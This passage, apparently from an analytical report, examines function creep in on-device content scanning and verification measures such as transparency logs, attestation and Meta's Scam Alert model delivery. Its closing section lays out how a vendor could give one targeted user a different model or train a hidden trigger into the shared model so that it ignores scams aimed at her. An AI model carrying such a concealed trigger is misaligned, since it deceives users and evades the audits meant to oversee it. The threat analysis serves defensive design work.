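If q, the yearly chance that a government forces an expansion, is 1 per cent, a single government has an 18 per cent chance of forcing one within 20 years. For a vendor that deals with ten such governments, n is 200 and the chance of at least one expansion is 87 per cent. Nobody can measure q, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, since a scandal in one country may deter other governments. But the formula explains why a scanner's narrow initial purpose does not reassure critics.

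### How much work a new target takes

Few people dispute that a vendor can retarget a scanner, though the effort depends on the scanner. In Apple's 2021 design, somebody would only have had to get more hashes onto the list. A nudity classifier can't recognise leaflets, for example, until the vendor retrains or replaces it. Scanning speech instead of pictures takes new software, but Abelson and colleagues point out that an ordinary update can deliver it. They also expect pressure to add face recognition, because NCMEC also looks for missing children.

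Text would be a natural next target for scanning. Europol, the EU's police agency, already searches text for about 5,000 words related to drugs and guns, including slang in several languages. If phones reported everyone who used more than a certain number of these words, Abelson and colleagues expect that many of the people reported would be journalists, novelists, hunters and gun collectors.

The best-known reply is *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent agency, GCHQ. They did not present the paper as government policy. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not work safely in many situations, and they wanted designers to treat each kind of abuse separately. To counter grooming, for instance, a language model on the phone could warn a child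 that a conversation was becoming dangerous and encourage the child to report it. For known abuse images, they suggested that independent child protection groups could vouch for the list of images.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the charity that supplies such lists in Britain, briefed peers for a House of Lords debate on the Online Safety Bill. IWF (2023) urged them to ask why technology companies had not yet explored Levy and Robinson's options. It also opposed amendments that, in its view, would let abuse images circulate freely in parts of the internet.

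Levy and Robinson's design for detecting grooming is a good but limited safeguard against expansion. A model that only warns the child gives a government nothing to read, and turning it into a reporting tool would require a visible decision and create a large accuracy problem. Their safeguard for known images is weaker. Independent groups can stop an employee or a single agency from secretly adding a picture, but a parliament could still add a second list by law.

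A device's physical design can firmly limit what it is used for. Abelson and colleagues mention speed cameras that detect only speeding at one location, and copiers whose software refuses to copy banknotes. A copier can access little besides the page on its glass. A phone is less limited because it holds its owner's pictures, messages and recordings, and the vendor replaces its software several times a year.

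### Keyword lists in Chinese apps

The most detailed evidence of how a list changes after release comes from Chinese messaging apps, because researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and elsewhere have extracted many of these apps' lists and tracked the changes.

YY, a Chinese live-streaming app, filters chat with a keyword list on the user's device. Ruan, Knockel and Crete-Nishihata reported in *Censored Contagion* (2020) that YY added 45 terms about the new coronavirus to its list on 31 December 2019, including references to an unknown pneumonia and to Wuhan's seafood market. Doctors in Wuhan had tried to warn colleagues the day before. YY only had to add words to the list, because the filter needed no new function to cover the new subject.

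TOM-Skype is a more worrying case because it went from blocking messages to reporting them. Skype offered this version of its program in China with a local partner, TOM Online. In 2006 Skype acknowledged that the program had a word filter, but said that it simply discarded unsuitable messages. Two years later, Nart Villeneuve's *Breaching Trust* (2008) showed that the program was uploading messages containing certain keywords to servers in China, where they were stored with almost no protection. Skype's president said that Skype itself had not known about the change and was asking TOM why it had been made.

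Citizen Lab found in 2013 that the Japanese messaging app LINE downloaded a list of banned words and blocked messages containing them if the user had set the country to China. Like Xiaomi's blocklist, the function was present but inactive elsewhere.

WeChat, China's largest messaging app, filters messages on its servers, but it shows that monitoring can extend to people who aren't censored. In *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), Knockel and colleagues sent politically sensitive files between accounts registered outside China. WeChat delivered the files, but it also analysed them and used the results to build a blocklist, which blocked the same files for accounts registered in China.

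These cases show that list-based filters are easy to retarget and that a blocking filter can become a reporting one without notice. They are weaker evidence that a child protection tool will turn political. Chinese law required companies to censor politics from the start, so the words YY added to its list served an existing purpose. Green Dam, which was presented as a pornography filter, is a closer example, but researchers found political phrases in its first version, so its political purpose was concealed rather than added later.

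### Demands for new targets in democracies

Something close to the copyright case that Abelson and colleagues predicted has already happened in Britain, though in a network rather than on phones. In 2004 the telecoms company BT introduced Cleanfeed, a system that blocked web pages on the IWF's list of child abuse sites. In 2011 several film studios asked the High Court to make BT use Cleanfeed against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The court agreed, partly because BT already had the technology and was using it for another purpose. In 2014 the court began ordering internet providers to block sites that sold counterfeit goods.

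The Cleanfeed case is good evidence for the claims about demand and refusal. Someone demanded a new target after seven years, and the studios won partly because BT already had the system. But the court decided in public after hearing both sides, and Cleanfeed reported nobody to the police. Blocking a piracy site is also very different from hunting dissidents. The case better supports a prediction that scanning will expand lawfully, step by step, than a prediction that it will be secretly abused for political ends.

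Governments have wanted to scan for more than child abuse images from the beginning. Abelson and colleagues note that the EU's push for client-side scanning, which began in July 2020, also concerned terrorism. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require companies to use approved technology against both abuse material and terrorist content, though the power covers private messages only for abuse material. The government told the Lords that Ofcom would not use the power on encrypted services until suitable technology existed.

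The history of hash lists is more encouraging for supporters of scanning. Companies have compared pictures on their servers with PhotoDNA hashes since 2009, and there is no well-documented case of a government getting political pictures into NCMEC's or the IWF's list. Scanning did expand in 2016, when Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube decided to match terrorist material as well, but they announced a separate shared database for it, and the child abuse lists kept their purpose. Hardly anyone outside can inspect these lists, so the lack of known misuse is only moderate evidence that none occurred. Still, a large political section would have been hard to conceal for so many years with so many people handling the hashes.

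### Apple's promise to refuse

In August 2021 Apple published an FAQ about its plan to match users' photos against a list of known child sexual abuse images. One question was whether governments could force Apple to add other images to the list. Apple answered that it would refuse such demands, and said it had refused earlier demands to weaken users' privacy.

Apple's best-known refusal dates from 2016, when the FBI wanted special software to help it unlock the iPhone of a dead attacker in San Bernardino, California. Apple argued that a court could not force it to create a new tool. Erik Neuenschwander, a privacy manager at the company, estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The FBI then found another way into the phone and withdrew, so the court never decided the dispute.

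The scanner would have weakened this defence. In 2016 Apple could point to the work involved, but BT could not in 2011 because Cleanfeed was already running. With a matching system on every iPhone, a government would have needed Apple only to add entries to a list. Apple tried to make this harder with safeguards such as taking hashes only from organisations in two countries, but it had written those rules itself and a law could have overridden them.

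Nobody tested the promise, because Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Apple told WIRED that companies could protect children without combing through personal data. The same day, it announced Advanced Data Protection, an option that end-to-end encrypts most of a user's iCloud data, including photos.

In August 2023 a campaign group called the Heat Initiative pressed Apple to bring the scanner back. Neuenschwander, by then the company's director of user privacy and child safety, refused for the same reasons the critics had given. He said that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and could create a desire to search other encrypted messaging systems.

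Apple knew the design better than anyone, so its change of mind deserves attention. But the letter cited no case in which scanning had expanded and no new discovery about the software. Apple was defending a decision it had already made, and it markets its products partly on privacy. It had considered the same danger manageable in 2021, when it wanted to launch the scanner.

Apple's withdrawal suggests that expansion is not inevitable. Researchers, civil liberties groups and customers objected, and Apple, the largest company to propose such a scanner, dropped the plan before switching it on. The same objections might not have stopped a second use once a billion phones had the scanner. Pressure on Apple to scan has also continued, and in December 2024 abuse victims sued the company for dropping the plan.

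### The secret notices over iCloud

Apple's willingness to refuse a government demand was tested in early 2025, though the demand concerned stored data, not scanning. British law lets the home secretary serve a company with a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the means of giving the authorities access to data. The company may not reveal that it has received one. In February the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice in January demanding access to encrypted iCloud data from users anywhere in the world.

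Two weeks later Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain. It did this instead of building a back door (Bergmann, *Großbritannien*, 2026). Apple also challenged the order before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but the Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a second notice, limited to British users.

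Apple did not build the access, as it had promised, but British customers still lost the encryption. Apple can read data that lacks this encryption and hand it over under a warrant. A company can refuse in this way only if the disputed feature is optional. Apple could withdraw an encryption setting from one country far more easily than a scanner that a law required on every phone.

Journalists revealed the first notice within weeks, and the loss of a feature showed every user that something had changed. A notice to add entries to an encrypted list would give users no such sign. Secret arrangements can last a long time if nothing visible changes. Abelson and colleagues give the example of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that American and German intelligence services covertly owned for decades while other governments trusted its products.

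The claim that outsiders can't see the change is therefore strong for orders under existing laws and for the contents of secret lists, but much weaker for expansions that need a new law, as most of the recent ones did.

### Britain from June to December 2026

In 2026 the British government moved from persuading companies to protect children, to considering a filter on every phone in the country. The table shows the steps.

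| Month | Phones affected | What the software would block | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Children's | Taking, sharing or viewing nude images | A challenge to Apple and Google with a three-month deadline, partly met |
| September | Any phone whose user has not proved to be an adult | The same, in the camera and all apps | The government has promised a law |
| November | Everyone's | Child abuse images, including AI-made ones, and livestreams | A proposal by MPs and peers, which the government is considering |

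Both companies made proposals by the deadline. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary told Parliament on 8 September that they had developed changes to make it harder for children to share nude pictures. There had also been progress on blocking such pictures instead of only blurring them. Apple had already linked age checks in its operating system to protections in iMessage and FaceTime. Nandy called the proposals a step in the right direction but announced that the government would legislate, and would reconsider if the companies found their own solution first.

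The UK Government's press release about the plan, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, lists the principles behind the law. Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send a nude image using any device feature, including the camera and other companies' apps. The filter must be on by default, and no user should be able to bypass it without passing a robust age check as an adult.

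Because of the age check, a rule about children would also put an active scanner on adults' phones. A new phone would treat its owner as a child until the owner proved otherwise, and some adults never would, because they didn't want to hand over an identity document or didn't care about nude pictures.

*UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that child protection groups supported the law, while privacy experts warned about scanning. The children's charity NSPCC described a similar call from parliamentarians for blocking on children's phones in *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026). The supporters' main evidence is that children are being talked into making the pictures themselves. IWF figures quoted by the government show that 91 per cent of reports of online child sexual abuse in 2024 contained images that children had produced. A list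 of known images can't catch a picture a child is taking now, so this part of the case for a classifier on the phone is strong.

The November proposal went further. According to Bergmann, who summarises a report in The Observer, the Conservative peer John Nash and the Labour MP Jess Phillips led a cross-party group that wanted filters on all smartphones and tablets, whatever the owner's age. Phillips had resigned as safeguarding minister in May, partly over the government's hesitation on such protections. The filters would check pictures and videos and obscure suspected abuse images before they appeared on screen. They would also prevent people from creating or livestreaming such material. Devices already sold would receive the filter in a compulsory update.

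On 1 December, Nandy said the government was considering such a requirement (Lynch, 2026, *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*). Its supporters reportedly included about 50 Labour MPs.

These six months are the best evidence so far that scanning on phones tends to expand. The June challenge was realistic partly because phones already had classifiers for nudity, including the one in Apple's Communication Safety. The government responded to Apple's and Google's partial measures by asking for more. Within ten weeks of the promise of a law for children, senior politicians were asking for a filter for adults, with a different target.

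But some of the evidence points the other way. No law had passed by early December, and Nash had already put similar amendments to the House of Lords and lost. Everyone involved also argued publicly for both measures as child protection, so the step from children to adults was not a secret departure from the original purpose.

As described, neither proposal would send a report to anyone, so by the definitions used here both would steer users without surveilling them. In its statement *BBC* (2026), the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch called the November plan "Nationwide spyware" and warned that companies might use wrongly flagged family photos to train commercial AI. The published outline doesn't require phones to upload pictures, so the objection about training concerns a possible later version. The group's other warning, that someone could repurpose the technology for wider surveillance,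 is more persuasive.

The most likely form of repurposing is a duty to report what the scan finds. A phone that hides an abuse image without reporting it would hold evidence of a possible serious crime. After the first murder or kidnapping by someone whose phone had blocked hundreds of such images, a minister would struggle to explain why the police had not known. The change would take a few lines of code and a short amendment to the law.

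Accuracy would be an obstacle, though perhaps not a decisive one. Bergmann notes that the group didn't specify how reliable the detection would have to be or what should happen after a false alarm. As with scam warnings, a duty to report would make each mistake far more harmful. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office found that almost half of the roughly 206,000 tips passed on from the United States in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. Those tips mostly came from companies' servers, which have more computing power than a phone.

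### Europe's proposal and its narrowing

The European Union has moved in the opposite direction for most of the past four years. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would have let authorities order services to look for abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted messages. Services would have had to scan encrypted content on users' devices (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The European Parliament rejected that part, and the member states did the same after years of negotiation.

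Hundreds of scientists had argued against it in open letters. In the letter of September 2025, they argued that no known detector could search the messages of hundreds of millions of people with an acceptable number of errors. They also warned that scanning on the device would create new means of surveillance and censorship, with an inherent risk of function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond its original one. They based the claim about errors on measurements, but their warning about function creep relies on political judgement, as anyone else's would.

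This outcome is important to the argument about expansion because elected politicians removed compulsory scanning of encrypted messages from a powerful institution's proposal after critics explained the danger. But phones did not yet have such a scanner, so the critics were opposing a new system rather than the extension of an existing one. By Volokh's reasoning, opposition has its best chance at that stage.

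The EU's separate rule on voluntary scanning has been more durable. Since 2021, a temporary exemption from privacy law has allowed companies to search private messages for abuse material. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that do so. The exemption was due to end in 2024, but the EU extended it to April 2026. *EU einig bei «Chatkontrolle»* (Pforzheimer Zeitung, 2026) reports that it then lapsed and that politicians agreed in July to bring it back. The renewed version lasts until April 2028.

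Netzwoche's *EU-Parlament bringt Chatkontrolle zurück* reports that the renewal passed Parliament even though a majority of members voted against it. Rudl attributes this to a procedural manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. The renewal applies only to unencrypted messages, according to ntv's *Meta & Co. dürfen in der EU bald wieder private Chats durchsuchen* (2026). So the exemption's scope has not grown, but lawmakers introduced it for three years and it will have been in force for most of seven.

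Child protection groups answer that stopping scanning is the greater danger. The IWF has campaigned for the permanent regulation with a mock petition that asks people to make it easier for abuse to spread. On the campaign's website, *The petition no one would sign*, the charity says that when one large social media platform stopped looking for abuse material in the EU in 2020, reports from EU services fell by 58 per cent within 18 weeks.

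The figure shows how much detection depended on a single company. It doesn't measure how many children went without help, because reports aren't equivalent to cases and the German police found so many reports irrelevant. According to the same website, EU countries hosted 63 per cent of the abuse web pages the charity dealt with in 2025. Hosting companies can remove web pages without scanning anybody's phone, so the IWF's evidence supports detection on servers and quick removal better than it supports scanning encrypted messages.

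Its argument does expose a gap in the critics' case. Even if scanning is likely to expand, a society could decide that protecting children is worth the risk. Abelson and colleagues reply that the benefit is smaller than it looks, because most threats to children come from relatives and acquaintances, only 1 to 2 per cent of child-welfare cases involve an imminent risk of serious harm, and a large volume of automated reports could make the urgent ones harder to find. Supporters and critics thus disagree about how likely scanning is to expand and how many children it would save, and neither side has good published figures for either.

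In June 2026 the negotiators were still arguing about whom to scan. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to allow services to scan all users without requiring it, while Parliament wanted to require them to scan only suspects (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). A sixth round of talks at the end of September brought no agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). Parliament's negotiators insisted that each search have a judge's approval, target particular users and look only for known material.

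The next round of negotiations is due on 8 December. The negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the law, but Reuter reports that the Irish presidency of the Council has proposed removing the express protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The proposal came to light in a document that the French news service Contexte leaked on 1 December. The German Bar Association warns that the deletion could make client-side scanning possible. That is a reasonable reading, although the deletion would not require scanning, and a messaging company would still have to decide to do it.

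The Council and the Commission also want to make voluntary scanning permanent, and negotiators have discussed a deal that would combine it with broader compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this compromise ridiculous because the dispute was over whether to choose mass scanning or targeted measures. According to Rudl, the presidency considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of the political groups, though it denied having contacted those leaders.

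The public knows about the proposal to delete the exclusion of encrypted messages mainly because someone leaked it. If the deletion survives, the EU will have reopened, in a few weeks and largely behind closed doors, a question its institutions seemed to have settled over several years. Parliament could still block the deletion, in which case the exclusion will have survived another attempt to remove it.

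## Signed models, public logs and attestation

A vendor's promise about its model is easier to rely on if breaking the promise would leave public evidence. Two techniques can provide such evidence. A transparency log is a public record that gains an entry with each release, and nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed. Remote attestation gives another party a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine is running. Both techniques are older than today's on-device models. In August 2026, Meta published a design that applies them to the on-device model behind WhatsApp's Scam Alert.

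### How a transparency log works

A signature proves the vendor approved a file, but the vendor could sign a different file for one user. If devices accept only files that appear in a public log, anyone who reads the log can see the extra version. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a certificate of origin and a log entry a certificate of intent. Someone who has stolen a signing key can sign a file, but can't pass it off as an official release without adding it to the log.

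The log also makes it much easier to find model versions sent to only a few users. Volunteers comparing their files would probably miss such a version, but if every device checks the log, one person reading it is enough to find it.

Web browsers already rely on public logs. Companies that certify the identity of websites record their certificates in these logs, which has greatly reduced the number of wrongly issued certificates, according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*.

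The operator of a log hashes each entry and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. Suppose the log has eight entries, A to H. The operator combines the hashes of A and B into a new hash, AB, and does the same to get CD, EF and GH. The operator then combines AB with CD and EF with GH, and finally combines ABCD with EFGH into a single root hash. The operator signs this root and publishes it as a checkpoint. Changing one character in any entry would change the root.

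An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. To check entry C, a phone needs only three other hashes: D, AB and EFGH. It computes

root = H(H(AB, H(C, D)), EFGH)

where H is the hash function, and compares the result with the published root. A log with a million entries needs only 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash has 32 bytes, so even a cheap phone can do this for every download.

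A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. If the log contained only A to D last month, its root was ABCD. The operator now supplies EFGH, and anyone who kept the old root can check that ABCD and EFGH together give the new root. If the operator had replaced B, this check would fail.

Observers have to keep a log's old roots. Google calls these observers witnesses and has published software for them. Third parties continually check the log of Pixel system versions. Google has not yet joined a public network of witnesses for its newer log of Android apps, but plans to, and encourages outsiders to monitor the log in the meantime.

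One of Google's logs contains a test entry that staff added by mistake. Google says it cannot delete the entry and presents this as proof that nobody can hide a malicious one either. This slightly overstates the case, because Google could publish a new tree without the entry, though anyone who had kept an earlier checkpoint would notice.

A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, one for the public and one for a single phone. Each would pass both checks, so someone could detect the deception only by comparing that phone's checkpoint with the public one. A phone can prevent this by accepting only checkpoints that independent witnesses have also signed, since the operator would then need the witnesses' help.

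### Attestation in two directions

A log can list a server's official software, but a user sending data also needs to know that the server is running it. In a typical design, a protected part of the server's processor hashes the software as it starts. The user's phone sends the server a fresh random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old answer. The processor then signs the hash, the random number and an encryption key, using a private key that the chipmaker built into the hardware. The phone checks the signature and looks for the hash in a public log. If everything matches, the phone encrypts its data so that only this server can read it.

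The phone's owner still has to trust the chip. In October 2025, TEE.fail described an attack that extracted attestation keys from some up-to-date servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machines, which a vendor or data centre operator already has.

Attestation can restrain the vendor when a phone checks the vendor's server, but it can also restrain the phone's owner when the server checks the phone. Google's Play Integrity service, for example, lets an app check whether it is running on a certified version of Android. Some banking apps don't work on phones that fail this check, including phones with GrapheneOS, even though that system was designed for better security. Owners can benefit from attestation too, since GrapheneOS offers an app that uses the same hardware to let one phone check another.

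The direction of attestation matters a great deal for scanning, because the technique that lets users trust a private server could also stop them from changing the software on their own phones. If a law required messaging apps to scan, a service could demand attestation from every phone and refuse to carry messages from any phone whose owner had removed the scanner. This would be a hardware version of Green's scenario, in which providers refuse data without a proof that it has passed a scan.

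Google's Private AI Compute handles requests too demanding for a phone. According to Google, the phone and the first server it contacts attest to each other. Google also checks the software of machines in the system against internal reference values before giving them credentials, so users must rely on Google for that step. The security company NCC Group has reviewed selected parts of the system, including the attestation and the cryptography of its log.

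### The design of Scam Alert

Meta updates the Scam Alert model separately from WhatsApp, so it can respond to new scams without making everyone upgrade the app. Separate downloads would normally make it easy to send particular users a different model. Meta describes several measures to prevent this, all of which also apply to experimental versions.

For each new version, Meta hashes the weights, the tokenizer (the file that determines how the software splits text into pieces for the model) and the other files. It lists these hashes in a manifest with the version number and the time. Meta then sends a hash of the manifest to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which signs it with a key that Meta does not have. The signed hash goes into a third-party transparency log before any phone can download the model.

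A phone requests the model from Meta's server through a relay, which hides the phone's internet address from the server but can't read the request. The phone also sends an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose. It sends the request at a random time so that the server can't recognise a user by when the request arrives.

WhatsApp then checks Cloudflare's signature against keys built into the app, looks for the manifest in the log and rejects outdated entries. It downloads the files and compares their hashes with those in the manifest. If any check fails, the app refuses to load the model.

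Testing new versions on some users gives companies a legitimate reason to send people different models. In Meta's design, the server offers the same choice of models to everyone, and each phone picks its group using a random number it generates locally. Meta can't change a group's properties after publishing them, and it can enlarge a group but not shrink it. The app also enforces a minimum size, so Meta can't create a group for one person.

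Users can turn on a local activity log that shows which messages the model flagged, whether a warning appeared and which model version was used. They can look up the corresponding public log entry on a Cloudflare website. This is more than most vendors offer, and it lets users notice when a warning came from a new version. But the activity log is a record of sensitive conversations that a controlling partner with the phone's PIN could read.

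Meta still wants to know how often warnings appear and what users do next. The phone counts these events itself, for example as three warnings in a day, and contacts Meta's system at random times when it is idle. It rejects a request for counts if the promised noise is too weak or the minimum number of contributors is too low. The phone sends the encrypted counts through a relay to a trusted execution environment, which is isolated hardware. Before sending anything, it checks the environment's attestation against a third-party log.

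One protected server collects counts from many phones and passes them to another, which merges them into totals and discards the individual counts. The second server withholds totals with too few contributors and adds noise to the rest. The post gives no figures for the noise or the minimum group size, so Meta's privacy guarantee is harder to assess than the one Apple published for landmark searches. Meta promised to publish the program that runs on these servers, the source code of the parts that matter for privacy, and a more detailed paper.

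### Who can obtain the weights

Meta's post is unclear about who can get the model's weights. Meta says it publishes them so that independent researchers can examine them, but the public record it describes contains only hashes. A hash can confirm that a researcher has the right file, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it. The post gives no public download link, but it says that experienced machine learning researchers in Meta's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, receive the weights.

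Everyone who turns on Scam Alert also has the model on their phone. A skilled user could probably copy it from an Android phone they fully control and compare its hash with the published one, so access probably extends beyond the researchers Meta has chosen. But each phone has only the version it downloaded, and an auditor would want every version in the log, including experimental ones that few people received. A public archive would give auditors all of them, and Meta could provide one cheaply because the model is small enough to run on ordinary phones.

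Before the beta test, Meta gave some outside researchers an early copy of the app to check that no message content left the phone. It gave others the weights to check that the model detected only scams. The post describes these tasks but not what the researchers found, and no independent assessment seems to have appeared since.

Press coverage has mostly repeated Meta's account. SecurityWeek summarised the signing and logging steps. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* (2026) stated that WhatsApp could detect scams without reading a message's content. This is misleading because the model on the phone analyses that content.

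### Sending one user a different model

Suppose a vendor using Meta's design wants to send a different model to one journalist, Ana. This model works normally except that it never warns about one group of hackers who pose as recruiters.

The vendor could first try replacing the file on the download server. Ana's app would compute a different hash from the one in the manifest and refuse to load the file. The same check would stop an intruder who had broken into the server.

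The vendor could then write a new manifest for the special model and ask Cloudflare to sign it. Cloudflare receives only a hash of the manifest and can't tell from it how the model behaves, so it would have no reason to refuse. The signature therefore protects against someone who can't use the vendor's normal release process, but hardly restrains the vendor. Ana's app would still reject the manifest unless it was in the public log. If the vendor added it, anyone could see that an extra version existed, though they might take it for an ordinary experiment.

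Getting this version to Ana would be the next problem, because the server can't tell which request is Ana's. If the vendor presented it as an experiment on 1 per cent of users, Ana's phone would have a 1 per cent chance of choosing that group. Assuming each experiment assigned groups afresh, the vendor would need 69 of them for an even chance of reaching Ana:

1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50

On a service with a billion users, each experiment would also send the special model to about ten million other people. A researcher among them could extract the model and investigate why it missed those scams.

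The vendor could target Ana better if the relay's operator revealed which request came from her internet address, because the server could then offer her phone a different choice of models. The special version would still appear in the log. To hide it, someone would have to show Ana's phone one log and the public another.

Cloudflare could prevent this, but it might also be able to help carry it out. It signs the manifests and runs the website where users check the log, so the system's independence seems to depend largely on one company. Cloudflare already audits WhatsApp's log of users' encryption keys. It says it checks that each update follows the last and has a unique digest, so that everyone sees the same history. A rogue employee at Meta couldn't get around such an auditor alone, but a court with authority over both companies might be able to by ordering them to cooperate in secret.

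The weakest point is WhatsApp itself, because the app verifies the signature, checks the log, picks the experiment group and decides what to do with the model's score. A vendor that could put an altered copy of the app on Ana's phone would have little need for a special model. The altered copy could skip every check and still show Ana a normal activity log. It could also report messages, which a special model could not do by itself because the model only estimates how likely a message is to be a scam.

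The police who altered the EncroChat app controlled its update server, but Meta would probably need help from Google's or Apple's app store to send an altered WhatsApp app to one particular person. Meta points out that researchers can examine the app to confirm that it performs the checks, but they would be examining the public version, which could differ from Ana's copy.

A public log of WhatsApp's own releases would help close this gap. Google's new log of Android apps covers only Google's own apps. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* reports that Google engineer Billy Lau said the company was working to include other developers. Ana's phone would also need something other than WhatsApp to check the log.

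Cloudflare (2022) describes Code Verify, a browser extension from Meta that hashes the code a browser receives from WhatsApp's website and compares the result with a hash from Cloudflare. Because the extension is separate from the website, an altered site can't switch it off. Meta publishes both, but the extension's source code is open and a user can keep an old copy. Meta's description of Scam Alert doesn't mention a comparable outside check of the phone app.

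### Logs and isolation at Google and Apple

The table compares Scam Alert with other parts of Google's and Apple's systems that use logs and isolation. Its last column matters because a phone's owner, or a researcher acting as one, needs access to find out what a model does.

| System | What the public log records | Who can inspect the software | Does isolation shut out the phone's owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
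| WhatsApp Scam Alert | Hashes of every model version | Chosen researchers and probably skilled users | No, the model runs in the app |
| Pixel system versions | A hash of each version | Anyone who downloads one | No |
| Google's Android apps | Each app's hash, name and version | Anyone with a copy | No |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Hashes of the server software | Researchers, in a virtual lab | It protects servers, not software on the phone |
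| Google's AISeal | Unclear from Google's general statements | Unclear for models inside it | Yes |

A Pixel owner can check the phone's system version by connecting the phone to a computer and running a Google tool, which reads a hash from the phone and reports whether the log contains it. Since the phone supplies the hash, a thoroughly altered system might return the official hash instead of its own. Google also offers a more demanding procedure that gives greater certainty. For everyone else, Android 17 introduces a built-in check that the phone is running an official, widely distributed version of the system, according to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026). The check starts on Pixel phones and is aimed at criminals who distribute fake versions of Android. It offers little protection against Google, which writes the software that performs the check.

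The log of Google's Android apps covers versions released after 1 May 2026. Apps that Google last updated before then have no entry, so a missing entry isn't always suspicious. Google also logs the parts of Android that it updates separately from the rest of the system. Any "one-off" version should therefore be detectable, even if it has a valid signature. But an app's entry identifies only its installation package, so the entry stays the same if the app later downloads a new model.

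Google uses a different safeguard for some of these downloads, Private Compute Core, which is an isolated area of Android for features such as live captions and suggested replies. Since Android 12, these features have had no direct internet access and have had to use a separate service whose source code is public. That service can download only "pre-specified global" models, according to *Android Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022). If "global" means the same for everyone, this rule is a direct obstacle to sending targeted users a different model. Researchers can look for the rule in the code, but the code doesn't show which models Google has specified or what they do.

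Owners may soon be able to see what data leaves the phone's secure sandbox. *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside your phone's secure sandbox* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported in August that a test version of Android 17 lets owners record the sandbox's outgoing data and download the record. The limited setting keeps up to three days of records and the detailed one up to 12 hours, each with a maximum of 100 megabytes. These records are better evidence than encrypted network traffic because the owner can read them, but the phone will already have deleted the relevant ones if the owner becomes suspicious a week later.

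Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system for AI requests that are too complex for the model on the phone. The servers need to read a request to answer it, so end-to-end encryption can't protect it there. Apple acknowledged in *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) that researchers generally have no way to verify a cloud service's promise not to record user data. Apple therefore publishes hashes of the server software, and phones check that a server is running approved software before it processes their requests. The design also gives Apple's staff no special access to running servers.

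Later that year Apple released a security guide and a virtual lab, as SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reported. Researchers can run the server software on a Mac and look for ways it might leak data, but with demonstration models instead of the ones Apple uses. The lab is therefore better suited to checking who can see a request than whether a model slants its answers.

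Chung and Badhe regard this evidence as stronger than a privacy policy but distinguish between the claims it supports. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that the software uses data only for the user's task. The lab provides evidence only when someone runs a test in it. An independent audit of Private Cloud Compute covered how Apple prepares the servers for use, not how the AI service behaves.

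Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that in 2026 the company began to extend the system to Google's data centres, using Nvidia's chips. The same requirements apply there, including the requirement that nobody can single out a particular user, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. Converge Digest reports that Apple keeps control of the software, the attestation and the log. But Google now has physical access to some of the machines, so the hardware has to protect users' data from Google as well as Apple. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide and research documents would follow later in the year, after the new servers had started work.

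AISeal, which Google announced in October, protects data on the phone by creating a protected virtual machine, in effect a second computer inside the phone with its own memory. The first version can hold the database of personal information that an assistant searches. Ang and Jiang describe running local models inside the virtual machine as a future step. An assistant could then look up a user's appointments and write a summary there, and only the finished answer would pass to the rest of the phone.

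According to the Android Open Source Project, neither Android nor a protected virtual machine can read the other's memory unless the other shares it. An attacker who has taken over Android therefore can't look inside the virtual machine, and neither can an owner or researcher who has done the same to their own phone. This helps someone whose phone contains spyware, but it could hinder outside scrutiny, because researchers have relied on this kind of access to extract models from apps. Once a detector runs inside AISeal, the phone's owner might see only its warnings.

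Google could make up for this by publishing the models and logging their hashes, but its statements are too general to show whether it will. It calls AISeal "verifiable", and its *Android's Agentic Future* states that "key parts" of its AI security architecture are open source, publicly logged and audited by outsiders. Neither statement identifies which models outsiders will be able to inspect. Certifying that the protected area is isolated would help users who fear hackers, but users who distrust a detector need to be able to inspect the detector itself.

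### The same file for everyone

People can use a log to check that everyone received the same file, but not that the file is harmless. The vendor that failed to send Ana a special model could instead train the ordinary one to ignore recruitment scams addressed to "Ana" from a certain newspaper. Every phone would receive the same version with a matching hash, and the model would still treat Ana differently. The vendor wouldn't need to know which download request was hers, because her messages would trigger the rule.

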